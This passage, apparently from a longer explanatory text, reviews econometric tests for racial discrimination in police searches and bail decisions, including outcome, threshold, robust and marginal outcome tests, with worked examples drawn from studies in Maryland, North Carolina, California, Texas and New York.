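| Group A | 10% | 100 at 10% risk, 100 at 40% | 25% |
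| Group B, same standard | 10% | 150 at 10% risk, 50 at 40% | 17.5% |
| Group B, lower standard | 5% | 100 at 5% risk, 100 at 45% | 25% |

Let $R$ be a driver's risk given everything the officer knows, and let $t_g$ be the threshold for group $g$. The search rate is the share of the group's stopped drivers whose risk is at least $t_g$, or $P(R \ge t_g \mid g)$. The hit rate is the average risk of those drivers, $E[R \mid R \ge t_g, g]$. The auditor wants to know $t_g$, but the hit rate also depends on how many drivers are far above it. This problem is called inframarginality. Comparing only the marginal drivers, those right at the threshold, would avoid it, but totals don't identify them.

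The distribution of risk can differ between groups for ordinary reasons. In *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) suggest that innocent members of a minority who expect unfair treatment may become nervous and evasive when an officer stops them, which makes them harder to tell apart from guilty drivers. As a result, more members of the group have middling risks and fewer have very high or very low ones, which changes the hit rate even if officers apply the same threshold to every group.

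### If drivers respond to the risk of a search

Knowles, Persico and Todd argued that inframarginality disappears once drivers' own behaviour is taken into account. Their model considers all drivers who look alike to an officer. Each gains $u$ by carrying contraband without a search, loses $j$ if an officer searches the car, and gets nothing by carrying no contraband. If officers search such drivers with probability $\gamma$, the average payoff from carrying is

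$$(1-\gamma)u - \gamma j.$$

Officers find a search worthwhile if the chance of a hit exceeds the cost of searching, $t$, measured against the value of a hit. Suppose drivers of one type carried contraband more often than that. Officers would search them every time, and carrying would no longer pay. If the drivers carried less often than $t$, officers would never search them, and all of them would start carrying. The situation is stable only when drivers of this type carry with probability exactly $t$ and officers search them with probability

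$$\gamma = \frac{u}{u+j}.$$

For example, drivers who gain 1 from carrying contraband undetected and lose 4 if caught are indifferent to carrying it when officers search one in five. Drivers who gain 2 and lose 4 are indifferent only when officers search one in three. Officers search the second type more often, but both types carry contraband equally often because the extra searches offset the larger gain. Every driver officers search is then a marginal case, so the hit rate equals the threshold and the outcome test works.

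In 1,590 Maryland searches, police found drugs on 34% of the Black drivers they searched, 32% of the white drivers and 11% of the Hispanic drivers. Chance could easily explain the difference between Black and white drivers. Under the model, the results were consistent with no prejudice against Black drivers but suggested prejudice against Hispanic drivers, though that group accounted for only 97 searches. The published version, Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), adds that if police value only large drug finds, the same analysis would suggest bias against white drivers.

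Even if the model is right, equal hit rates do not mean that innocent people are treated equally. In the model, unprejudiced officers may search one race more often because its members are more tempted to carry drugs. Economists call this statistical discrimination. It makes innocent drivers of that race more likely to be searched. Knowles and colleagues regard it as efficient for catching drugs but recognize that it may be unfair.

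The argument requires every type of driver to be deterrable. Dharmapala and Ross (2003), in a reply also titled *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, point out that police never see most of the drivers on a road. If officers observe a driver with probability $m$, the search rate that would leave the driver indifferent becomes

$$\gamma = \frac{u}{m(u+j)}.$$

With $u=1$, $j=4$ and a one-in-ten chance of being observed, this equals 2. A search probability can't exceed 1, so these drivers always carry contraband, even if officers search every one they observe. Their risk is 100%, far above any threshold, so the problem of inframarginality returns. If one group contains more of these drivers, unprejudiced officers will have a higher hit rate for that group, so equal hit rates could conceal prejudice against it.

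Dharmapala and Ross re-analysed the Maryland data to see how much this mattered. With all searches included, Black and white men had nearly equal hit rates. If the people who always carry are serious traffickers, an auditor should leave out searches that found felony quantities. Among men, the hit rate was then five percentage points lower for Black drivers than for white drivers, which is weak evidence of prejudice against Black men. If the people who always carry are minor offenders, the auditor should leave out the small finds instead. The hit rate was then 13 points lower for white drivers, which suggests prejudice against them. The same records are therefore consistent with prejudice against Black men, no prejudice, or prejudice against white drivers, depending on how drivers behave.

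The equilibrium model also predicts that if officers value all hits equally, hit rates will be the same for any two kinds of driver that officers can tell apart, not only for different races. An auditor can check this. Men and women in Maryland had similar hit rates. But Dharmapala and Ross found that searches between 6 a.m. and 4 p.m. succeeded over five percentage points less often than searches at other times, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Officers know what time it is when they search, so at least one of the model's assumptions was wrong. Dharmapala and Ross's extended model couldn't explain this result either.

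Knowles and colleagues also worked out the case where drivers ignore the risk of a search. In that case, unprejudiced officers would have equal hit rates only for the marginal drivers in each group, and the overall hit rates could differ.

### Comparing officers of different races

Anwar and Fang (2006) proposed comparing groups of officers with each other. Suppose white officers search 2% of white drivers and 6% of Black drivers, while Black officers search 3% of white drivers and 4% of Black drivers. If both groups stop similar drivers and judge them equally well, a higher search rate must mean a lower threshold for searching. White officers therefore have the lower threshold for Black drivers and the higher one for white drivers. If one group were just more willing to search in general, it would search more drivers of both races, so at least one group must use different thresholds for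 Black and white drivers.

Each step of the comparison looks at two sets of officers dealing with drivers of the same race. This avoids inframarginality because the risks of Black and white drivers are never compared. But the comparison can't show which officers are biased. In the example, white officers may be too suspicious of Black drivers, or Black officers may be too suspicious of white ones.

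As Simoiu and colleagues note, the method also misses a bias that officers of different races share. If Black officers searched 3% of white drivers and 8% of Black drivers, they would search both groups more often than white officers do. Because the ranking of officers would be the same for both groups of drivers, the test would find no bias, even if every officer had a much lower threshold for searching Black drivers. Mason used a different test on Florida Highway Patrol data and reported evidence that all officers were biased against Black men and Latino drivers.

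### Estimating the thresholds themselves

Simoiu and colleagues tried to estimate each group's threshold directly. They began with a hypothetical case in which both standard tests give the wrong answer. Officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. Both tests suggest bias against red drivers, because they are searched more often and those searches succeed less often. The tests would be right if the threshold were 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which could produce these rates. But the same rates could arise with a blue threshold of 25%, which would mean bias against blue drivers, if officers could tell guilty from innocent more easily among blue drivers than among red drivers.

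The four rates alone therefore can't reveal which group faces the lower threshold. Simoiu and colleagues' "threshold test" adds assumptions about how risk is distributed and combines data from many police departments. It assumes that each stop works as follows:

1. The officer sees a driver of race $r$ in department $d$ and correctly judges the driver's risk, $p$. The model draws $p$ from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. One parameter, $\phi_{rd}$, sets the average risk, and another, $\lambda_{rd}$, sets how widely risks vary.
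2. The officer searches the driver if $p$ is at least $t_{rd}$, the department's threshold for that race.
3. A search finds contraband with probability $p$.

The researchers then look for the risk distributions and thresholds that best reproduce the search and hit rates in the records. With four racial groups and 100 departments, there are 400 combinations of race and department. Each has three unknowns, so there are 1,200 in all, but the records supply only 800 rates. To reduce the number of unknowns, the test assumes that

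$$\phi_{rd} = \operatorname{logit}^{-1}(\phi_r+\phi_d), \qquad \lambda_{rd} = \exp(\lambda_r+\lambda_d),$$

where $\operatorname{logit}^{-1}$ converts any number into a probability. Each distribution now combines an effect of race, the same in every department, with an effect of department, the same for every race. This leaves 606 unknowns. The method is Bayesian, meaning that it starts with a broad range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. It also pulls estimates for departments with few stops towards the average.

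Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold | 95% interval for threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

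The hit rates for Black and white drivers differ by only three points, but the estimated threshold for white drivers is about twice as high. For Asian drivers, the outcome test suggests bias because their hit rate is below that of white drivers, but the two groups' estimated thresholds are close, which suggests little or no bias.

Of the 100 departments, the benchmark and outcome tests both suggested bias against Black drivers in 57, both suggested bias against white drivers in one, and disagreed in 42. The threshold test estimated a lower threshold for Black drivers in nearly all 100.

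Police in Raleigh searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. Judged by hit rates alone, the department would appear biased against white drivers, because searches of them succeeded less often. But the threshold test estimated that officers searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was above 6%, and white drivers only when it was above 9%. By its estimates, the hit rate was higher for Black drivers because more of them showed obvious signs of guilt, with Black drivers four times as likely as white drivers to have a risk above 20%. The records offer some support for this, because stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search based on contraband the officer reported seeing, and such searches succeeded 52% of the time.

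### How far the threshold test depends on its model

The estimated thresholds depend on the assumed shape of the risk distributions, because the records don't show any individual driver's risk. The model reproduced search rates almost perfectly and hit rates to within about three percentage points. This fit is weaker evidence for the estimated thresholds than it seems, because in the hypothetical case of the red and blue drivers, two opposite sets of thresholds produced exactly the same rates.

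The results also depend on the assumption that race has the same effect on risk everywhere. Suppose that, in one city only, Black drivers were unusually likely to leave drugs in plain view. The model has no term for a racial difference in risk specific to one city, so it might attribute the resulting search and hit rates to a different threshold. Raleigh could be such a city, so its estimated thresholds are less certain than the statewide pattern.

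Simoiu and colleagues checked the test for several other weaknesses. In simulated data, letting the threshold vary at random from stop to stop made little difference. When they replaced race with the day of the week or the season, the test found only small differences, as it should. Black and Hispanic drivers also had lower estimated thresholds than white drivers when they analysed each year, time of day, age group and sex separately.

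Some searches, such as those of people on probation, legally require less evidence. If Black drivers were more often on probation, their average threshold could be lower without any bias. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only searches that officers had justified by probable cause, leaving out those that probably involved probation. The estimated thresholds were 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. The disparity was in the same direction as before, but the white threshold was now five times the Black one, up from about twice. The test is therefore better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is.

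Officers might search for cocaine on weaker evidence than for marijuana, and might more often suspect Black drivers of carrying cocaine. The researchers couldn't rule out this alternative explanation because the data don't record what officers suspected.

### Requiring both tests to agree

Gaebler and Goel's "robust outcome test" makes weaker assumptions but is inconclusive more often. It suggests bias against a group only if officers search its members more often and those searches succeed less often. The auditor needs only each group's search rate and hit rate.

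Their theorem shows when this combination is sufficient. It assumes that officers search members of group $g$ whenever $R \ge t_g$. It also requires that, as risk rises, the proportion of people at that risk who belong to group $b$ either never falls or never rises. In symbols, $P(G=b \mid R=r)$ must be monotonic in $r$. If

$$P(D=1 \mid b) > P(D=1 \mid a) \quad\text{and}\quad P(Y=1 \mid D=1, b) < P(Y=1 \mid D=1, a),$$

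then $t_b < t_a$, so officers do search group $b$ on weaker evidence. (The simplest version also assumes that every level of risk occurs in both groups.) Statisticians call the condition the monotone likelihood ratio property, because it is equivalent to saying that the ratio of the two groups' risk distributions always moves in one direction.

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024), an earlier version, gives a short proof. The condition implies that one group is riskier in a strong sense. At any threshold, the riskier group has at least as large a share of members above it, and those members have at least as high an average risk. Now suppose that group $b$ does not face a lower threshold. If $b$ is the less risky group, its search rate can't be higher, because its share of members above any given threshold is no larger and its own threshold is no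 lower. If $b$ is the riskier group, its hit rate can't be lower, because its members above any given threshold have at least as high an average risk, and raising the threshold can't reduce that average. So $b$ can't have both a higher search rate and a lower hit rate unless its threshold is lower.

At least one of the benchmark test and the outcome test must be right. The auditor doesn't know which, but when the two tests agree, their shared conclusion must be correct.

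The condition fails when officers can tell risky drivers from safe ones much more easily in one group than in the other. The bail example in which the court had full files on one group and empty files on the other was an extreme case. In the hypothetical case where blue drivers face the lower threshold, blue drivers are more common at very low and very high risks and red drivers are more common in the middle, so the proportion of red drivers rises and then falls as risk increases. Both tests wrongly suggest bias against red drivers.

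Decision-makers can create the difference themselves. Gaebler and Goel mention redlining, in which American lenders ignored evidence of individual creditworthiness to justify refusing loans to racial minorities. An auditor who assumes that both groups are equally easy to assess could miss this, because the assumption fails when the members of one group all look alike on paper.

### Evidence for the condition

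Gaebler and Goel checked the condition with estimated risks in four settings: loan defaults on an online lending platform, re-arrests among defendants in Florida, weapon possession among pedestrians whom police had stopped in New York, and bar exam passage among law students. They compared Black with white people and Hispanic with white people. In every comparison, the smaller group's share rose or fell fairly steadily as risk increased, but never perfectly steadily.

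They then simulated decisions using these estimated risks and many combinations of thresholds for Black and white people. When the robust test was conclusive, it almost always identified the right group, and when the thresholds were equal, it was almost always inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test often suggested bias against the group that the simulated decision-maker favoured. The simulation shows that small departures from the condition, like those in the four datasets, do little to reduce the robust test's accuracy.

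However, the check relies on models that estimate risk from recorded information. The lending model learned from people who had received loans and the weapons model from pedestrians whom police had frisked, so selective labels affect both. The theorem also concerns risk as the officer could judge it using private information, such as a person's manner, and records can't show whether manner is easier to read in one group than in another. Gaebler and Goel acknowledge that their risk estimates are approximate.

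### California: 2.8 million stops

California requires police to record the apparent race of each person they stop, whether they search that person and what they find. Gaebler and Goel analysed 2.8 million stops from 2022 by 56 law enforcement agencies, each of which had stopped at least 1,000 Black, 1,000 Hispanic and 1,000 white people. They left out stops involving arrest warrants, probation or parole, where different rules apply.

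The robust test suggested discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. By contrast, the ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people. In most of those agencies, as in Raleigh, officers searched Black people more often than white people and found contraband in a larger share of those searches.

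Gaebler and Goel consider bias against white people in so many agencies implausible, given earlier research on policing. They add that such results make it easy to dismiss the outcome test even where it suggests bias against minorities. The robust test is inconclusive when the two rates point in different directions, so it removes the grounds for accusing those agencies of bias against white people but doesn't show what happened in them.

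Chance probably doesn't explain the overall pattern. If the differences between Black and white people had been only noise, about 14 of the 56 agencies would have met the test's criteria for bias against Black people and about 14 for bias against white people. Instead, 33 met the criteria for bias against Black people and almost none for bias against white people. A single agency's result is less certain, because tiny differences in the two rates are enough to meet the criteria. The 2024 version recommends testing both differences for statistical significance and relying on the weaker result.

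The main doubt is whether the monotonicity condition holds. Gaebler and Goel couldn't check it in California, where officers often record details about a person only after searching that person. They relied instead on the New York data, which isn't an exact comparison. In New York, the white pedestrians police stopped were more likely than the Black pedestrians to be carrying a weapon. In California, where most stops involve vehicles, the white people stopped were probably less likely than the Black people to have contraband.

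### When the robust test gives no verdict

An inconclusive result can mean that there is no bias or that the test has missed it. Suppose officers in the earlier examples had stopped 1,000 drivers from each group. They searched 200 from each, so the search rates would be equal whichever standard they used for group B. The robust test would then be inconclusive in both examples, which avoids a false accusation in the one where officers used the same standard for both groups but misses the double standard in the other.

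The test is most likely to miss bias when the groups differ greatly in risk. Suppose officers search group A drivers whose risk is at least 10%, making 200 searches with a 25% hit rate. They search group B drivers whose risk is at least 5%, and their 500 searches include 100 drivers at 5%, 100 at 10% and 300 at 40%. These searches produce $5+10+120=135$ hits, a rate of 27%. Group B has both the higher search rate and the higher hit rate, so the test is inconclusive, even though officers search its drivers at half the risk. Group B's hit rate would fall below group A's only if a larger double standard added enough low-risk searches. In Gaebler and Goel's simulations, inconclusive results were especially common for law school admissions, where the groups' chances of passing the bar exam differed most.

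When the test is conclusive, it shows which group faces the lower threshold, but not how much lower or why. It can't distinguish a deliberate double standard from an overestimate of one group's risk, since both mean that group faces a lower threshold of true risk.

The test also covers only people whom police stopped. If officers stop Black drivers on flimsy grounds but then apply the same search threshold to everyone, the test won't detect the bias in the stops. Testing the stops in the same way would require a count of everyone whom police could have stopped. Gaebler and Goel point out that researchers could count residents or people present during the day, and could weight either count by time spent outdoors.

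## Does looking only at borderline cases settle whether there is bias?

Totals are misleading because they include people far from the decision threshold, so an obvious remedy is to look only at marginal cases. Suppose a judge releases white defendants with up to a 40% risk of missing court, but Black defendants with only up to a 25% risk. Then white defendants at the threshold will miss court 40% of the time, and Black defendants at the threshold 25%. Economists call comparing these two rates a marginal outcome test. Court records don't show which defendants were borderline, but researchers can use differences between judges to infer how such defendants behave.

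### How stricter and more lenient judges reveal the margin

When two judges hear similar cases and one is slightly more lenient, the extra people whom the lenient judge releases are close to the stricter judge's threshold. Nobody can name them, because each defendant appears before only one judge. Their failure rate nevertheless follows from each judge's totals:

$$\frac{F_1-F_2}{R_1-R_2},$$

where $R$ is again the share of cases a judge releases and $F$ the share that end in a failure to appear. Chen and colleagues showed that this formula usually gives the wrong answer for the risk of all defendants, because it describes only the extra people released. Here, those are the people the auditor wants to study.

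| | Released, of 1,000 | Failed to appear | Failure rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, stricter judge | 700 | 105 | 15.0% |
| White defendants, more lenient judge | 720 | 113 | 15.7% |
| Black defendants, stricter judge | 650 | 100 | 15.4% |
| Black defendants, more lenient judge | 670 | 105 | 15.7% |

In this invented example, the average failure rates are almost the same for both races, so the ordinary outcome test would not indicate bias. But 8 of the 20 extra white defendants failed to appear (40%), compared with 5 of the 20 extra Black defendants (25%). With so few people, that difference could easily be chance, so a real study needs far more cases. It also needs many judges whose release rates are close together, because if the next judge were much more lenient, the extra people would include many who were far from the threshold.

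Arnold, Dobbie and Yang applied this idea to bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia, using misconduct before trial as the outcome. They found that both Black and white judges were biased against Black defendants, and that the bias was substantially larger among inexperienced and part-time judges. The version published in 2018 reports suggestive evidence that the judges relied on inaccurate stereotypes that exaggerate the danger of releasing Black defendants.

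The calculation assumes that, within each race, a more lenient judge releases everyone a stricter judge would release, plus some others, which economists call monotonicity. Suppose instead that the lenient judge releases 30 people the stricter judge would have jailed, 9 of whom fail to appear, but jails 10 people the stricter judge would have released, 6 of whom would have failed to appear. The lenient judge then has 20 more releases and 3 more failures, so the formula gives a risk of 15%, even though the risk is 30% in the first group and 60% in the second. Judges who differ in how accurately they assess defendants' risk, as radiologists differ in how accurately they read X-rays, would violate the assumption in this way.

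### Texas: when marginal and average rates are the same

Data on police searches can show how far marginal and average rates differ in practice. Feigenberg and Miller (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Cannot Be Justified by Efficiency*, studied drivers whom Texas state troopers had stopped for speeding. On a given stretch of highway at a given time of the week, shift schedules and the troopers' exact positions largely determine which trooper stops a driver. Troopers searched about 1% of these drivers on average, but a tenth of the troopers searched almost nobody and another tenth searched 3% or more.

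Let $s$ be the share of stopped drivers a trooper searches and $H(s)$ the share of stops in which the trooper finds contraband. The average hit rate is $H(s)/s$. The marginal hit rate is the slope $H'(s)$, the share of additional searches that would find contraband if the trooper searched slightly more drivers. If troopers started with the most suspicious drivers, the slope would fall as they searched more, and the marginal rate would be below the average. Feigenberg and Miller found that troopers who searched twice as often found contraband about twice as often. In that case, $H(s)=hs$ for a constant $h$, and both rates equal $h$.

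Two checks supported this result: following drivers whom troopers had stopped more than once, and comparing stops on either side of the borders between patrol areas, where the mix of troopers changes abruptly.

After adjustment for the place and time of the stop, troopers were about 170% more likely to search Black drivers than white drivers and 70% more likely to search Hispanic drivers than white drivers. Compared with searches of white drivers, searches of Black drivers were about 15% less likely to find contraband, and searches of Hispanic drivers about 30% less likely. Adjusting for earlier stops, criminal history and neighbourhood income removed about half of the Black–white gap in search rates and a third of the Hispanic–white gap. The estimated share of borderline searches that found contraband was similar for Black and white drivers and lower for Hispanic drivers. A marginal outcome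 test, which compares these shares, would therefore suggest bias against Hispanic drivers but not against Black drivers, even though troopers searched Black drivers at the highest rate.

The straight line suggests an explanation. Troopers may be able to pick out a pool of drivers worth searching, but not to tell which of them are most likely to have contraband. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white drivers look suspicious, and 30% of each group are carrying something. Searching 30 of the Black drivers and 10 of the white ones yields 12 hits on average, and so does searching 20 of each. The marginal hit rate is 30% for both races, so a trooper who searches three times as many Black drivers as white ones passes the test, even though this finds no more contraband than treating both groups alike.

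Feigenberg and Miller conclude that Texas troopers could find more contraband with the same total number of searches while searching every group at the same rate. This conclusion depends on what happens when an individual trooper searches more or less often, and that can't be determined from comparisons between troopers alone. An estimate based on changes in the same trooper's search rate over time was similar but imprecise.

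Feigenberg and Miller also found little sign that drivers responded to the risk of a search, which casts doubt on the deterrence model of Knowles and colleagues.

### When the judge weighs something else

A more basic objection applies even if an auditor knows the marginal rates perfectly. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, show that these rates need not reveal whether a judge is biased. In their model, a judge releases a defendant of group $g$ whose other characteristics are $v$ if the defendant's true risk is at most

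$$t(g,v) = c(g,v)+\lambda(g,v)+\beta(g,v).$$

The first term, $c$, is the harm the judge expects jail to do, such as the loss of a job. The second, $\lambda$, is how much the judge underestimates the risk. The third, $\beta$, is the judge's personal taste for releasing such a person. Under one of their definitions, a judge is unbiased if $t(g,v)$ is the same for defendants who differ only in race.

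A hypothetical judge tolerates more risk from parents of small children because jailing them does more harm. The auditor's data do not record which defendants are parents. The table shows only borderline defendants, in two possible cases. In both cases, half of all defendants of each race are parents, so parenthood is unrelated to race.

| | Borderline parents | Other borderline defendants | Marginal failure rate |
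|---|---|---|---|
| Judge C, white defendants | 30, at a 40% threshold | 10, at a 20% threshold | 35% |
| Judge C, Black defendants | 10, at a 40% threshold | 30, at a 20% threshold | 25% |
| Judge D, white defendants | 10, at a 40% threshold | 30, at a 20% threshold | 25% |
| Judge D, Black defendants | 30, at a 30% threshold | 10, at a 10% threshold | 25% |

Judge C uses the same two thresholds for both races but appears biased against Black defendants, because more of the borderline white defendants are parents. Judge D's thresholds are ten points stricter for Black defendants, whether or not they have children, but the test detects no bias. If all 40 of Judge D's borderline Black defendants were parents, their failure rate would be 30%, and the test would suggest bias against white defendants.

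Random assignment of cases and a larger sample don't solve this problem. The auditor has measured the marginal rates correctly, but they are averages over people to whom the judge applied different thresholds. A similar problem arises if the judge cares only about court appearances but mispredicts them. Canay and colleagues point to Kleinberg and colleagues' evidence that judges underestimate the risk of defendants who face a minor charge but have serious prior convictions. Such errors change the true risk at which the judge detains a defendant, and can invalidate the test even if they are unrelated to race.

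The decision-maker may also have an aim that justifies different marginal rates for different groups. *Outcome Tests for Policies* (Lee, Pai and Vohra, 2021) considers an institution that announces a policy and expects people to adapt to it. For example, a police force might search drivers until the last search, including its deterrent effect, is worth as much as a 10% chance of finding contraband. If deterrence is worth four percentage points for one group and one for another, the force would stop at marginal hit rates of 6% and 9%. It would fail the outcome test even if it had no prejudice. An auditor would need to know how each group responds to searches, which is hard to estimate.

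### The restriction that rescues the test

Canay and colleagues show that the test works if the threshold doesn't depend on anything missing from the auditor's data, except possibly the judge and the defendant's race. Everyone in group $g$ at the margin then has a risk of exactly $t_g$, so the difference in marginal failure rates equals the difference in thresholds. The auditor learns which group the bias disadvantages and how large the bias is.

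If the data record parenthood, the auditor can compare parents with other parents and avoid the problem with Judges C and D. Otherwise, the restriction is demanding. The judge must not favour people for their looks or way of speaking, and any racial bias must be equally strong against every member of the group. Neither the judge's prediction errors nor flaws in the recorded outcomes may vary with characteristics the auditor can't see. Canay and colleagues think the restriction may be reasonable for loan officers, who have a well-measured goal and detailed data on past borrowers. It is much harder to defend for bail judges, because many American jurisdictions tell them to consider how serious any misconduct might be as well as how likely it is.

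Like Rambachan's test, this one therefore depends on an assumption about which facts may affect the judge's aims. Even when the assumption holds, a difference in thresholds can come from dislike of a group, mistaken beliefs about it, or a belief that jail harms its members less.

An auditor can check one consequence of the restriction. If judges differ only in a single threshold for each race, a more lenient judge must have riskier marginal defendants, so the marginal failure rate should rise steadily with the release rate. Canay and colleagues remark in the 2020 version of their paper that Arnold, Dobbie and Yang's estimates look roughly flat for Black defendants and may even fall for white ones, though they are noisy. Nobody had formally tested the slopes, so the estimates give a reason to doubt the restriction but don't refute it.

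In a correction, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang kept their model of judges but redefined a biased judge as one whose threshold is higher for marginal white defendants than for marginal Black ones. This makes the test valid by definition. But as Canay and colleagues point out, the two sets of defendants may differ in ways other than race. Judge C would count as biased largely because the test compares white parents with Black defendants without children.

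### What unequal marginal rates do show

Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, replies that the test can be informative without the restriction if the question is different. Suppose a judge ranks defendants by an accurate prediction of the outcome the law cares about and applies one threshold $t$ to all of them. The prediction may use race and any other information, $S$. Then, for each group $g$,

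$$E\big[Y^* \mid E[Y^*\mid g,S]=t,\; g\big]=t.$$

If a prediction is accurate, people with a predicted risk of 30% fail to appear 30% of the time, whatever their race. Unequal marginal rates therefore rule out every explanation based on accurate predictions, even if the auditor doesn't know what information the judge had. Hull defines racial bias as the absence of any such explanation.

Under this definition, the test is right about Judge C, who gives parents extra weight and so doesn't rank defendants only by their risk of missing court. That is useful to know if the law allows no other aim. But "racial bias" is a strange name for giving parents extra weight, because changing only a defendant's race would not change Judge C's threshold. Hull puts departures from ranking by risk in the same category as mistaken beliefs.

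Hull also argues against Canay and colleagues' definition, using the example of a judge who forgets to ask defendants about their jobs but otherwise predicts risk as accurately as possible and applies a 30% threshold to everyone. Compared with a prediction that includes employment, this judge underestimates the risk of unemployed defendants and overestimates that of employed ones. Under Canay and colleagues' definition, the threshold of true risk varies with employment, so the test is uninformative. Under Hull's definition, the judge passes, because the predictions are accurate given what the judge knew and the threshold is the same for both races. Hull's answer seems better here, since the judge is careless but treats the two races alike.

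Hull's paper also uses the slopes to check whether an individual judge's choices are consistent with accurate predictions. They are if the judge's marginal failure rates rise with the release rate. In that case, if the rates are also equal across races at the judge's actual threshold, the choices look like those of a judge with one threshold. Otherwise, they look like those of a judge with a different threshold for each race. If the rates don't rise, accurate predictions can't explain the judge's ranking, even with two thresholds, so the judge is either mispredicting or pursuing another aim.

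These describe the judge's choices, not the thinking behind them. A judge with inaccurate beliefs and an offsetting preference could make the same choices as an accurate, even-handed one. The slopes are also hard to observe, because most studies estimate them by comparing different judges. If judges differ in skill, the curve across judges may be flat even though each judge's own curve rises.

Hull disagrees with Canay and colleagues mostly about what "bias" should mean. On either view, unequal marginal rates are evidence that a judge isn't applying one threshold to accurate predictions of the measured outcome. To conclude that the judge has a stricter threshold because of race, an auditor must also assume that nothing else hidden from the auditor affects the threshold.

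### Comparing people who would have behaved the same way

A judge can also pass the marginal test while releasing equally qualified people from different groups at very different rates, as in the earlier example where the judge had full court files for one group and empty files for the other. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) therefore set out to measure disparate impact whatever its source.

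They compare the release rates of white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning the same answer to the question of whether they would miss court or commit a new offence if released. Let $A_g$ be the release rate among members of group $g$ who would behave, and $B_g$ the rate among those who would not. With $\mu$ as the share of all defendants who would misbehave if released, the measure is

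$$\Delta=(A_w-A_b)(1-\mu)+(B_w-B_b)\,\mu.$$

This seems to require knowing how every jailed defendant would have behaved. But if assignment is as good as random, the auditor needs only one unknown number for each race, the average risk $\mu_g$. The court's records give the share of the group that a judge releases, $R_g$, and the share that the judge releases and that then misbehaves, $F_g$. It follows that

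$$A_g=\frac{R_g-F_g}{1-\mu_g}, \qquad B_g=\frac{F_g}{\mu_g}.$$

For example, a judge sees 100 white defendants with an average risk of 20% and releases 80, of whom 8 commit misconduct. The judge also sees 100 Black defendants with an average risk of 40% and releases 60, of whom 12 commit misconduct. Among defendants who would behave if released, the judge releases 72 of 80 white defendants (90%) and 48 of 60 Black defendants (80%). Among those who would misbehave, the judge releases 8 of 20 white defendants (40%) and 12 of 40 Black defendants (30%). The raw gap in release rates is 20 points, but the gap between defendants who would behave the same way if released is 10 points. The other 10 points reflect the difference in average risk.

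The average risks are hard to estimate because no judge releases everyone. If one did, the misconduct rate among that judge's released defendants would be the rate for the whole group. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull instead extend the trend across real judges. Suppose one judge releases 60% of Black defendants and 20% of those released misbehave, while another releases 80% and 30% of those released misbehave. A straight line through those two points gives an estimated average risk of 40% at a release rate of 100%.

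This method doesn't require judges to rank defendants in the same order, which is an advantage over the marginal test. But its result depends on how the trend continues beyond the most lenient judges. If the true average risk of Black defendants in the example were 45% instead of 40%, the gap among defendants who would behave would shrink from 10 points to about 3.

In New York City, white defendants' release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants'. In their most conservative estimate, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull attributed 4.2 of those points, or 62%, to disparate impact and the rest to differences in risk. Adjusting for facts such as criminal history and type of crime reduced the 4.2 points by only 0.7. They estimated that 87% of judges released Black defendants less often than white defendants with the same potential for pretrial misconduct. The gap was larger among stricter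 judges and among those who saw relatively few Black defendants. The main result held up under several ways of extending the trend.

In a more detailed model with stronger assumptions, the gap came partly from racial bias at the margin and partly from accurate predictions that differ by race. Black defendants' higher average risk widened the gap, but judges' less precise information about them narrowed it. The imprecise information probably had this effect because New York judges release most people. A judge who knows little about a defendant relies on the group's average risk, which is usually low enough for release. In the example with empty files, poor information had the opposite effect because the average risk was above the threshold.

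### Does inframarginality come back?

Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, object that this measure can indicate disparate impact even when a judge applies the same rule to everyone. Their example has two groups of 100 defendants. Low-risk defendants have a 10% chance of violating the terms of release, and high-risk defendants have a 40% chance. The judge can tell the two risk levels apart, and releases every low-risk defendant and jails every high-risk one.

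| | Low risk (released) | High risk (jailed) | Released, among those who would comply | Released, among those who would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 70 | 30 | 63 of 81 (78%) | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| Group 2 | 60 | 40 | 54 of 78 (69%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |

Here $\Delta$ is about 9 percentage points, so the measure counts nearly all of the 10-point gap in release rates as disparate impact. The judge could reduce $\Delta$ only by jailing some low-risk people or releasing some high-risk ones.

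This is another example of inframarginality. Many high-risk people would have complied, but nobody could have identified them in advance. Because group 2 has more high-risk members, a larger share of its compliant members are in jail. Grossman and colleagues find that the measure correctly shows no disparity under a uniform rule if risk is perfectly predictable or if both groups have the same distribution of risk. The further a setting is from these conditions, the more the groups' risks affect the measure, along with the judge's rule.

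Arnold, Dobbie and Hull intended to count disparities that come from accurate predictions and from characteristics other than race, so Grossman and colleagues' example doesn't show a mathematical error in their work. In the example, a compliant person in group 2 does have a lower chance of release than one in group 1. But we can't tell from the New York figure how much of the 4.2 points a judge could remove while still releasing people in order of risk. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull simulated race-specific release quotas for all judges and found that these could almost eliminate the disparity. In the example, such a quota would make the judge treat two people with the same risk differently.

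### Which comparison fits the law?

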